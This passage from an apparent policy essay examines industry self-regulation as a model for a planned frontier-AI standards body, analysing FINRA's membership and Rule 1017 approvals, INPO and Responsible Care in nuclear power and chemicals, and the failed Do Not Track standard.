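DLJ's threat was credible because a broker could do business without the exchange. Today, a broker that quits the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) usually has to close. FINRA is a private not-for-profit self-regulatory organisation, formed in 2007 when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the NYSE. It is the model for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026.

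The 1934 act requires brokers to register with the SEC. Section 15(b)(8) forbids a registered broker to trade securities off an exchange unless it belongs to a registered securities association. FINRA is the only such association open to ordinary brokers, so those that trade off an exchange must join it. Until Congress ended this option in 1983, a broker could stay out of the association and be supervised directly by the SEC.

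The exemption is narrow. Even before the SEC proposed tightening it in 2022, a firm had to belong to a national exchange, carry no customer accounts and earn very little from trading elsewhere (SEC proposal, reproduced in RegAlert, 2022). Traders who deal for themselves on an exchange could meet those conditions, but a broker with customers could not.

FINRA in turn answers to the SEC. After its board approves a new rule, FINRA must file it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and generally has up to 240 days to approve or reject it. Some rules take effect on filing. Members can appeal FINRA's penalties to its National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

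FINRA can censure a firm, fine it, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar individuals from the industry. Nearly every broker must belong to FINRA, so V in the stay-or-leave condition includes the firm's whole securities business. A firm would gain by leaving only if the new product were worth more than the rest of that business, and it would also need permission to sell the product somewhere else.

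### Rule 1017: approval before new business

Expulsion applies to a firm that has already broken a rule. FINRA also requires a member to get approval before it enters a materially new line of business, under Rule 1017, *Application for Approval of Change in Ownership, Control, or Business Operations*.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-15* sets out what counts as a "material change in business operations". The term covers three changes in particular:

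- removing or altering a restriction in the firm's membership agreement, the contract that FINRA may require a firm to sign when it joins;
- acting for the first time as a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a security), as an underwriter of new securities, or as a dealer that trades on its own account;
- adding an activity that requires more net capital, which is roughly the cash and easily sold assets that a broker must hold beyond its debts.

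The definition "is not limited to" these changes, so FINRA can treat others as material. Firms also need approval for a large expansion in salespeople, offices or markets, but a safe harbour lets them make smaller expansions without applying. NASD adopted the definition in a notice that presented the new membership rules as a way to make applications more efficient without weakening investor protection (NASD, 2000).

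A firm files a continuing membership application (CMA) describing the change in detail. FINRA's staff then assess whether the firm would still meet the standards for admission after the change, including adequate capital, controls and supervision. They must also weigh the public interest and the protection of investors. Rival firms have no vote, and the rule gives them no ground to object that the new business would take their customers.

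The firm may not start the new business until the proceeding ends, unless the staff agree. FINRA's *Changes of Ownership or Control* explains that a firm must give at least 30 days' notice of a change of ownership but can complete it while staff are still reviewing it. Staff may impose restrictions in the meantime, and the firm may have to unwind the deal if they refuse approval. FINRA thus controls new business more tightly than new owners, the subject of DLJ's dispute with the exchange. It also reviews a new shareholder only at 25 per cent or more, so the many small buyers in an offering like DLJ's would not need review.

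### A broker adds crypto assets

Suppose a small broker passes on customers' orders for ordinary shares, never trades for itself, and has a larger firm hold its customers' securities. It must keep at least $50,000 in net capital. It now wants to buy tokenised shares, which are digital tokens that represent company shares, and sell them to customers from its own inventory.

The broker would be acting as a dealer for the first time, and its minimum net capital would rise to $100,000. Either fact alone would make the change material. If the broker also wanted to hold customers' tokens, the minimum would be $250,000, and staff would want to know how it planned to keep the tokens safe.

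Bitcoin is harder to classify, because it is not a security and the examples named in the definition mostly describe securities business. A broker that only refers customers to a separate bitcoin exchange might not match any of them. But its membership agreement may limit it to certain activities, and the definition is open-ended enough that FINRA could still call the change material. The broker would therefore be sensible to ask FINRA's staff first, through a materiality consultation. In July 2026, FINRA also asked every member to report its current and planned crypto activities (FINRA 2026).

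If the broker in the example applies on 1 March, the rule's time limits work out as follows.

| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reject an incomplete application or ask for more information | 30 days after filing | 31 March |
| The firm answers | 30 days after the request | 30 April |
| Staff interview the firm | 30 days after the answer | 30 May |
| Staff issue a written decision | 30 days after the interview | 29 June |
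| Without a decision, the firm may appeal to FINRA's board | 180 days after filing | 28 August |
| The board orders a decision or asks staff to justify the delay | 7 days after the appeal | 4 September |
| The board's longest extension runs out | 30 days | early October |

If staff ask for nothing and hold no interview, they must decide within 45 days, by 15 April. But they can ask for more information at any time, and they then have 30 days from the latest answer to decide. If they miss every deadline, the firm can complain to FINRA's board, but the rule doesn't allow it to treat the application as granted. A firm that is refused can ask the National Adjudicatory Council for a review, and the board may then choose to take up the case, but the refusal normally stands during the review.

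### What prior approval does to the temptation

Prior approval lets FINRA learn of a new product while it is still a plan. A trade association usually learns of a forbidden product when the member launches it, and by then the member has customers and revenue to defend. FINRA's staff can also approve a plan with conditions, for example by limiting the firm to certain customers in its membership agreement, so FINRA has more options than giving up the rule or losing the member.

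It also makes a breach easier to prove, because FINRA needs to show only that the firm started a material new business without approval, not that the product harmed anyone.

The fines for skipping the application are small, however. FINRA censured CV Brokerage and fined it $5,000 for starting a research business without applying and for another violation, according to BrokeAndBroker, a blog about brokerage discipline. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failing to Obtain Approvals* describes a firm that filed its application five years after one change in ownership and more than a year after another. It accepted a censure and a fine of about $15,000. Amounts like these would not deter a firm with a profitable product. The rule has force because FINRA can stop the business and, if the firm persists, end its membership.

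A new product that does not amount to a material change needs no approval under the rule, and FINRA may learn of it only later. In 2010 FINRA proposed, among other changes, that firms give 30 days' notice of new products and services. Brokers objected that this reached too far into routine business, and InvestmentNews' *Take two for Finra on advance-notice rule* reports that FINRA's board agreed to issue a revised version. Although FINRA has the law behind it, Rule 1017 today contains no general duty to give notice of new products.

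### Complaints about delay and control

Members complain most about the burden. An *Anonymous Comment on Regulatory Notice 25-07* describes membership reviews as far from collaborative and says that FINRA sends small and mid-sized firms repetitive requests for documents while large firms dominate its discussions. One unsigned letter is weak evidence of how long reviews take, but its concern applies to any system of prior approval. An established firm that already has permission to deal in a product benefits while a newcomer waits, and a large firm can more easily pay lawyers and compliance staff to see an application through.

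FINRA responds that it is rewriting its rules. Its April 2026 progress report described a broad review meant to leave more room for innovation (FINRA, 2026). According to its October 2026 policy agenda, the board had approved a first set of changes to membership applications, and staff planned to file them with the SEC by the end of the year. A second set was due in the second quarter of 2027. FINRA had not amended Rule 1017 in the preceding twelve months, so applicants in autumn 2026 still faced the old timetable.

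Critics of FINRA disagree about whether the industry has too little control over it or too much. Burton (2017), in *Reforming FINRA*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls it "largely unaccountable to the industry or to the public". Peirce, in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, a paper she wrote before she became an SEC commissioner, argues that FINRA is no longer a self-regulator because it has government-backed control over its members. Stoltmann and Edwards, of PIABA, an organisation of lawyers who represent investors, argue in *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry has substantial control over FINRA's operations. PIABA's *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA's Systematic Problems* (2026) calls for Congress to step in, although it considers FINRA worth fixing.

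In a speech about the self-regulatory model, a FINRA official replied that some of the criticism, though not all, came from misunderstanding how FINRA works. The SEC can veto FINRA's rules, which is a fair answer to the charge that nobody controls it. This answers the investors' lawyers less well, because the SEC may never hear of the rules that members talked FINRA out of proposing.

Their concern has a precedent. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that Nasdaq's market makers, who were NASD members, had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC required NASD to include independent outsiders in its governance. FINRA's board has since had a public majority. In April 2026, ten seats belonged to the industry, one to the chief executive and the rest to public governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

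On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that balance. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, leaving the public with 41.7 to 47.4 per cent of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared in 2006, when NASD gave up ownership of Nasdaq, and that professional staff, independent adjudicators and the SEC protect its independence. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

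Those safeguards matter for new products because FINRA staff decide applications under Rule 1017. But the board can order staff to issue an overdue decision and can review appeals, so under the proposal incumbents would hold most of the votes at FINRA's final stage of review. The SEC could take until July 2027 to rule on the proposal.

### The constitutional challenge

The legal backing that stops brokers from leaving FINRA has also exposed it to constitutional challenges. Opponents, including brokers facing expulsion, have argued that if FINRA is a private body, Congress cannot give it government power without close government supervision, and that if it is part of the government, the president must be able to appoint and remove its leaders.

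Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, brought the main case. In 2019 FINRA charged it with misusing customers' assets and collecting unreasonable fees, and in 2022 a FINRA panel imposed a permanent bar and ordered it to repay customers more than $2.3 million. Alpine sued that October. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel it, after finding that it had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and taken more than $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

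In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine in this way before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm must close its securities business, and a later win at the SEC cannot undo that. One judge wanted to go further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings, according to *Piecing Alpine Together*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields.

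The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. The Justice Department had called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" at that stage, since Alpine had already won relief on part of its argument, according to *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) by Venable, another law firm. FINRA changed its rules to match the appeals court's decision. An expulsion now takes effect only after the SEC finishes its review or, if the firm does not request one, after the 30-day deadline for requesting it passes, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*.

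By late April 2026 federal trial judge Beryl Howell had dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she considered FINRA a private body "subordinate to the SEC" and noted that many of its actions have no legal effect until the SEC approves them. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and found that her court had no jurisdiction over the eighth.

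Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld FINRA's authority that June. It rejected the argument of Eric Smith, the founder and majority owner of a brokerage, that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the court closed by questioning whether regulators can try such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud. If courts extend that ruling to FINRA, it would still control membership and new business, but fining members would become slower and more expensive.

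## Nuclear power and chemicals: one coalition with penalties and one without

FINRA keeps its members because federal law makes almost every broker join. Every American electricity company that runs a reactor belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's safety body, although no law requires it to. The chemical industry's safety code, Responsible Care, punished hardly anyone but also kept its members. Break-ups alone cannot show what makes a coalition last, because the survivors may have had the same weaknesses. These two cases therefore serve as a comparison.

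### Why nuclear operators founded INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. It wanted stricter federal standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. The utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO's leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, that by April and May many in the industry saw a need to help each other focus on safety.

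Until then, operators had little to do with one another. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about the industry after the accident, writes that officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". After the accident, every company knew that the next one, at any plant, could turn the public against them all.

### Inspections, grades and peer pressure

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in 2011. INPO then had about 400 staff, including about 60 on loan from utilities, and paid salaries that matched the industry's. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection.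 The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and then took a week or two to write and review its report.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, and does not publish the grades. At a conference each year, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it immediately. At the conference dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

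INPO also meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Secrecy spares a company public embarrassment, but it prevents outsiders from checking the inspectors' work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

Plants improved a great deal after 1979. INPO's president told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor had gone from 63 to about 91 per cent of its maximum output, and from seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than to the NRC or the owners' wish to sell more electricity.

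### Insurance as the cost of leaving

INPO's hold on its members depends partly on an insurer. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required operators to insure each site for the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. An NRC fact sheet puts the minimum at $1.06 billion and names only one seller, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns. NEIL requires each licence holder either to be an active member of INPO or to tell NEIL promptly that it has left and show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. No company had tried the second option by 2011, and the National Commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. NEIL also charges less to insure plants with good INPO grades.

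The law does not mention INPO, but it requires insurance, and the only insurer expects INPO membership. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. When the NRC closed the two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, the operator spent an extra $5 million a month on replacement electricity, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Roughly, then, an owner of two reactors would save $1.9 million a year by leaving INPO and risk losing $60 million a year. Leaving would pay only if the chance of losing its insurance, and with it the right to run the plant, were below about one in thirty. The Peach Bottom figure is older, so adjusting it for inflation would lower that threshold further.

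### Peach Bottom, 1987–1988

The National Commission treats Peach Bottom as the episode that made INPO's reputation. In its account, INPO's complaints prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and INPO then helped to force out the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, which ran it. Documents from the time support the second claim better than the first. The most detailed is a letter of 11 January 1988 from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

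INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low". By 2011 a 5 was supposed to lead to a shutdown, but in 1986 Peach Bottom kept running. Pate went to Philadelphia that April to complain in person about an error with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. In the autumn the grade improved to 4.

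Late in 1986 the company assigned six engineers from General Electric to the control room shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) records that on 24 March 1987 the agency received information that operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC ordered the plant shut a week later. By then INPO had been warning the company for more than two years.

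The company then asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers, but resisted the panel's advice. Its recovery plan mostly blamed the plant's staff. When INPO's inspectors reported more problems in October, the chief executive asked whether they realised that the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its interviews with staff, and gave way only when Pate insisted. The interviews described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

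In his January letter, Pate went over the executives' heads. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", blamed the company's senior management, and asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert. On 7 March the company announced that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire in April. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988) records the change. In August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). It let the plant restart in April 1989.

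INPO's pressure failed while the reactors were running. It forced out the executives only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed the agency's permission to reopen it.

### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster. Members of the American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant tended to tell one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

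Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain actions but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required a continuing reduction in waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company, but by the late 1990s it had not expelled any for neglecting the codes.

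Both industries relied on embarrassment among executives. At INPO, the embarrassment came from grades given by outside inspectors. At the chemical association, the company's own chief executive vouched for its performance, so an executive could avoid embarrassment by reporting progress.

### What King and Lenox measured

King and Lenox tested whether the chemical code had any effect, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox compared them with the other companies.

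Adding up pounds of chemicals would treat a pound of arsenic like a pound of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that companies must report if they spill it. Arsenic has a limit of one pound and isopropyl alcohol a limit of 5,000, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its line of chemicals that year:

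E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the facility's size, measured by employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers fitted separately for each line of business and year. A facility's relative score was the standardized difference between its actual emissions E and its expected emissions E*, so a positive score meant that it was dirtier than similar facilities. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by each facility's share of the company's production. King and Lenox measured improvement as the fall in the company's score over the following year, and also tracked the percentage change in total emissions.

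Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, as one would expect, since such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. After 1990, members improved their relative scores more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the decline sped up only among non-members.

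The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had few changes in membership to compare. The models also explained only a small part of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The database also doesn't cover accidents or how companies dealt with their neighbours.

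King and Lenox suggest that the code worked as a "smoke screen". A company could point to its membership after an accident, and outsiders could not tell which members had made an effort. They also suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Barnett and King found that accidents stopped hurting other companies' share prices after 1989, which fits the first suggestion well. The code may have repaired the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner.

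Letting members set their own targets also helps to explain why the chemical coalition lasted. Such members have little to gain by quitting, so D in the stay-or-leave condition is small. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to escape the dirty ones' reputation. The coalition could survive without penalties because it demanded so little, so its survival is poor evidence that a demanding rule can work without penalties.

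### Outside checks on the chemical code

To keep members from hiding behind the code, King and Lenox proposed "informed outsiders", meaning regulators or independent certifiers who could inspect a company and attach consequences to the results. The association moved in that direction, and by October 2002 it had replaced the codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties had to verify, according to the industry's reply to their research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

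It is uncertain whether outside checks reduced pollution. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before the change to outside checks. In 2002 Lenox attributed the industry's continuing improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, neither of which depends on a certifier. Verification means that a chief executive can no longer be the only judge of the company's progress, but it does not set a limit on emissions.

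### Whether a new business has ever tested INPO

INPO looks like the stronger coalition, but its members all sold the same product. Its standards cover how to run a reactor, and no member could make money by launching a product the standards forbade. According to King and Lenox, Rees also pointed out that the industry had few companies, that government regulation limited competition among them, and that the NRC stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's record shows that a coalition can resist the everyday temptation to spend less on safety, but it is much weaker evidence that one can survive a new product category.

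The nearest thing to such a test before 2026 came in January 2018, when NextEra Energy left the industry's lobbying body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). NextEra ran eight reactors, but it also owned more than 16 gigawatts of wind and solar power and some gas plants. NEI had supported a federal proposal to guarantee that coal and nuclear plants recovered their costs, which would have hurt the rest of NextEra's business, as Utility Dive reported. NextEra objected to paying for lobbying against its own interests. Its fee of about $3 million a year provided roughly 5 per cent of NEI's income, according to Mintz (2018), in *Once allies, NEI and utility gird for trial*. Entergy, another reactor operator, left soon afterwards.

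NEI could penalise a company by withholding the database that operators used to screen workers. It denied NextEra access unless the company paid $860,000. NextEra sued, and in September a federal judge ruled that NEI was within its contractual rights (Bolado, 2018, *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit*). Losing the database was a nuisance when a plant needed hundreds of temporary workers for refuelling, but it was not enough to keep NextEra in the group.

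Both companies belonged to INPO in 2026, as did every American utility with a nuclear plant. INPO may not lobby, so owning wind farms gives a member no reason to quarrel with it, and a member that left would put its insurance at risk. The two bodies differ in both lobbying and the penalty for leaving, so the case cannot show which mattered more. Wind power was also not a new business for NextEra. The federal proposal had put its existing businesses in conflict with each other.

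New reactor companies are a more direct test. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. Three more left the possibility open, including Aalo Atomics, whose adviser said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small commercial reactors. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, so the objection has some substance. A consultant who used to work for the NRC said newcomers hold back because they have not seen what INPO does for a plant's reliability and regard it as red tape.

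These companies never joined INPO, so they cannot defect from it, but an accident at one of their reactors would still damage its members. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer plant inspections, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The agency would be relying more on INPO while some new operators were considering running reactors without it.

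In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. It is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming cooled by liquid sodium instead of water, and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Its new technology did not keep it out, though it joined before it had a reactor for INPO to grade. Insurers may do more than INPO to persuade the companies still outside to join, because they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Many of those companies are still years from generating electricity.

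## Web browsers and advertising: how the Do Not Track standard failed, 2011–2019

The companies that tried to agree on a rule for tracking people across the web were in different businesses, unlike INPO's members, which all ran reactors. Some made browsers, others sold advertising, and Microsoft and Google did both. An advertising network places advertisements on many websites and recognises a visitor from one site to the next using a cookie, a small file that it stores in the visitor's browser. If someone reads about Hawaii on one of these sites, the network can then show that person holiday offers on a news site. The trade calls this behavioural advertising.

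Do Not Track let people ask advertising networks not to track them. Whenever a browser requests a page, or an advertisement within a page, it sends a few lines of text. A browser with Do Not Track switched on adds the line "DNT: 1", meaning the user prefers not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" means the user allows tracking, and no line means the user has stated no preference. The signal does not block tracking, so it works only if the network that receives it chooses to obey. In the final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, Fielding and Singer (2019) warn that "merely expressing a preference does not imply that all recipients will comply".

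### The promise of February 2012

In December 2010 the FTC called for a simple way to refuse behavioural advertising, and browser makers began to add a Do Not Track signal. Early in 2011 Microsoft put it into Internet Explorer 9 and asked the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, to make it a standard. W3C's working group first met that September and included browser makers, advertising companies and privacy campaigners. It planned one document on how browsers should send the signal and another, which caused most of the trouble, on how websites should respond to it.

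The advertisers already had their own scheme, run by the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a group led by six advertising and marketing trade associations. The scheme let people click an icon and opt out of behavioural advertising. The opt-out was a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies lost it. The Better Business Bureaus and the Direct Marketing Association policed the scheme and could report companies to the government if they refused to comply.

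On 23 February 2012, at a White House event on privacy, the alliance promised to honour a browser signal too and expected to have the system working within nine months. Arnold & Porter's *Consumers to Control Industry's Cookie Appetite* (2012) reports the White House's statement that companies delivering nearly 90 per cent of behavioural advertisements, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, had agreed to comply.

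The alliance's managing director said in his Senate testimony, *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards* (Mastria, 2013), that the promise applied only if the browser had explained the effect of the choice, including that companies might still collect some data, and the user had then "affirmatively chosen" it. It did not apply if someone else, such as a software company, had made the choice.

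The FTC could have taken action against a company that publicly promised to follow the finished standard and then ignored it, as the campaign group EDRi pointed out. But the law did not require any company to make that promise.

### Microsoft switches the signal on

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10, the browser in Windows 8, would send "DNT: 1" unless the user turned it off. In *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy*, Brendon Lynch, the company's chief privacy officer, argued that people's data should be shared only if they consciously choose to share it. He acknowledged that Microsoft's own advertising network did not yet respond to the signal, though the company said it intended to treat it as an opt-out.

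The next day the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2012), a founder of the alliance, accused Microsoft of acting without industry discussion or consensus. Advertisers argued that a default expresses the browser maker's preference, not the user's. Microsoft responded by planning to tell people about the setting while they installed Windows, as Lynch (2012) described in August. Users who accepted the recommended "Express Settings" would send the signal, and those who chose "Customize" could switch it off. Microsoft also cited its own survey, in which 75 per cent of American and European computer users wanted the signal on by default.

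This did not satisfy the advertisers. In October the ANA (2012) published a letter from its board, whose members came from companies such as Procter & Gamble, General Motors and Coca-Cola. The board wrote that the default could cut off data from up to 43 per cent of American browsers, which was Internet Explorer's share of the market. It also objected to the installation screen, comparing the question there to asking television viewers whether they wanted advertisements. Viewers would probably say no, the board argued, and the programmes that advertising paid for would disappear. The comparison implies that advertisers also feared what people would choose if asked.

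Days later the alliance announced that its members could ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10 without penalty, according to Out-Law News (2012), and Yahoo said it would ignore it. Advertising companies had been divided on the question. In June, Mayer (2012), a Stanford researcher in the working group, had counted Microsoft and a smaller firm, AdTruth, as willing to honour a signal that was turned on by default, while people from Adobe, Google and Yahoo preferred not to.

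### The Apache patch

Roy Fielding of Adobe, who was editing the W3C specification, was also a developer of Apache, the software that ran about 60 per cent of websites. He responded by changing Apache so that it deleted the signal from any request sent by Internet Explorer 10. The Register (2012) quotes his explanation that "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards."

The patch also deleted the signal for people who had deliberately chosen it. A website that receives "DNT: 1" cannot tell whether the user ticked a box, clicked through an installation screen or has antivirus software that adds the line. Sites therefore could not reliably apply the alliance's rule, which was to honour the signal only when the user had chosen it. MediaPost's *Apache Won't Override Do-Not-Track Headers* (2012) reported that Apache had reversed the patch by 9 October, before Windows 8 went on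 sale later that month. The patch had little practical effect, but it showed that a single developer could cancel the signal for much of the web.

### The advertisers change their offer and leave

By the following summer many more browsers were sending the signal. On 3 July 2013 Mike Zaneis, the lawyer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, another of the alliance's founders, told the working group that his members were receiving it from 20 to 25 per cent of users and expected 50 per cent soon. W3C's minutes, *Tracking Protection Working Group Teleconference* (2013), record him saying that the industry had once been ready to treat the signal as an opt-out, but "That is no longer tenable." He added that the advertisers had fought "tooth and nail" over defaults but were now willing to drop the issue.

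In exchange, they wanted the signal to require less of companies. Under the alliance's new proposal, a company that received "DNT: 1" would have to remove some identifying details from its data, such as the exact addresses of the pages a person had visited. It could still record that the person was interested in travel and choose advertisements on that basis. Anyone who wanted to stop behavioural advertising would still have to use the alliance's cookie. The working group's chairman asked whether this amounted to "data hygiene", and Zaneis agreed that it did.

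The chairmen rejected the proposal in mid-July. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), they found it "less protective of privacy and user choice" than the alliance's earlier initiatives. They kept their own draft, under which companies would avoid giving each user a unique identifier where a reasonable alternative existed. Advertisers considered this vague and unworkable.

The alliance left the W3C working group on 17 September 2013. In his withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) blamed the group's procedures and its failure to define even the word "tracking" after two years. He did not mention Microsoft, whose default he had attacked in the Senate five months earlier. Mayer, who wanted a stronger standard, had also resigned because he saw no route to agreement, which gives some support to Mastria's complaint about procedure. Some of the alliance's member associations stayed in the group,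 according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. In June 2014 the alliance asked W3C to abandon the effort.

### Microsoft retreats and Twitter gives up

In April 2015, Microsoft announced that its future browsers would leave the signal off unless the user turned it on (Microsoft, 2015). The latest draft of the standard required users to choose the signal deliberately, and Microsoft did not want websites to ignore it because it was on by default. The concession came a year and a half after the alliance had left and did not bring the advertisers back.

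Some companies, including Twitter, had honoured the signal without waiting for a standard. Twitter treated it as an instruction not to collect data about people's visits to other websites, and privacy advocates praised the company. In May 2017 Twitter announced that it would stop honouring the signal on 18 June, under a new privacy policy that let it follow users' interests more closely and target advertisements at them. It offered new settings to limit this. The Associated Press (2017) noted that Twitter had just reported its first fall in quarterly revenue since it went public.

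Twitter said that it had honoured Do Not Track voluntarily in the hope of encouraging other companies, but that "an industry-standard approach to Do Not Track did not materialize", as MarTech's *What you should know about Twitter's latest privacy policy update* reports. There had been no such standard during the years when Twitter honoured the signal either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the pressure for revenue was a better explanation, since Twitter earned less from showing users who sent the signal advertisements unrelated to their browsing. Aleecia McDonald (2017), a former chair of the working group, similarly wrote that the signal "was getting in the way of their new approach". Both were campaigners for the signal and had no inside knowledge of Twitter's decision, but the timing supports them, because Twitter stopped honouring the signal when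 it began to rely more on the data it had been giving up.

W3C closed the working group on 17 January 2019. It published the specification as a note instead of a standard because too few companies had adopted it and no others had indicated that they planned to.

### Whether Microsoft broke the agreement or it was already worthless

According to advertisers, Microsoft helped to make a bargain at the White House and broke it three months later to sell a product. Much of this is accurate. Microsoft had agreed to comply with the alliance's conditions, which excluded choices made by a software company. The browser was not a new line of business, but Microsoft treated the default as a selling point, and Lynch said the company would "compete on privacy". Like Lorillard with its tar figures, Microsoft would keep any customers it won, while other companies would bear most of the lost advertising income.

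Microsoft had a better defence against the charge that it broke W3C's rule. The working group agreed in June 2012, after Microsoft's announcement, that browsers should not turn on Do Not Track by default, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013). But Microsoft knew of that agreement when it released the browser in October.

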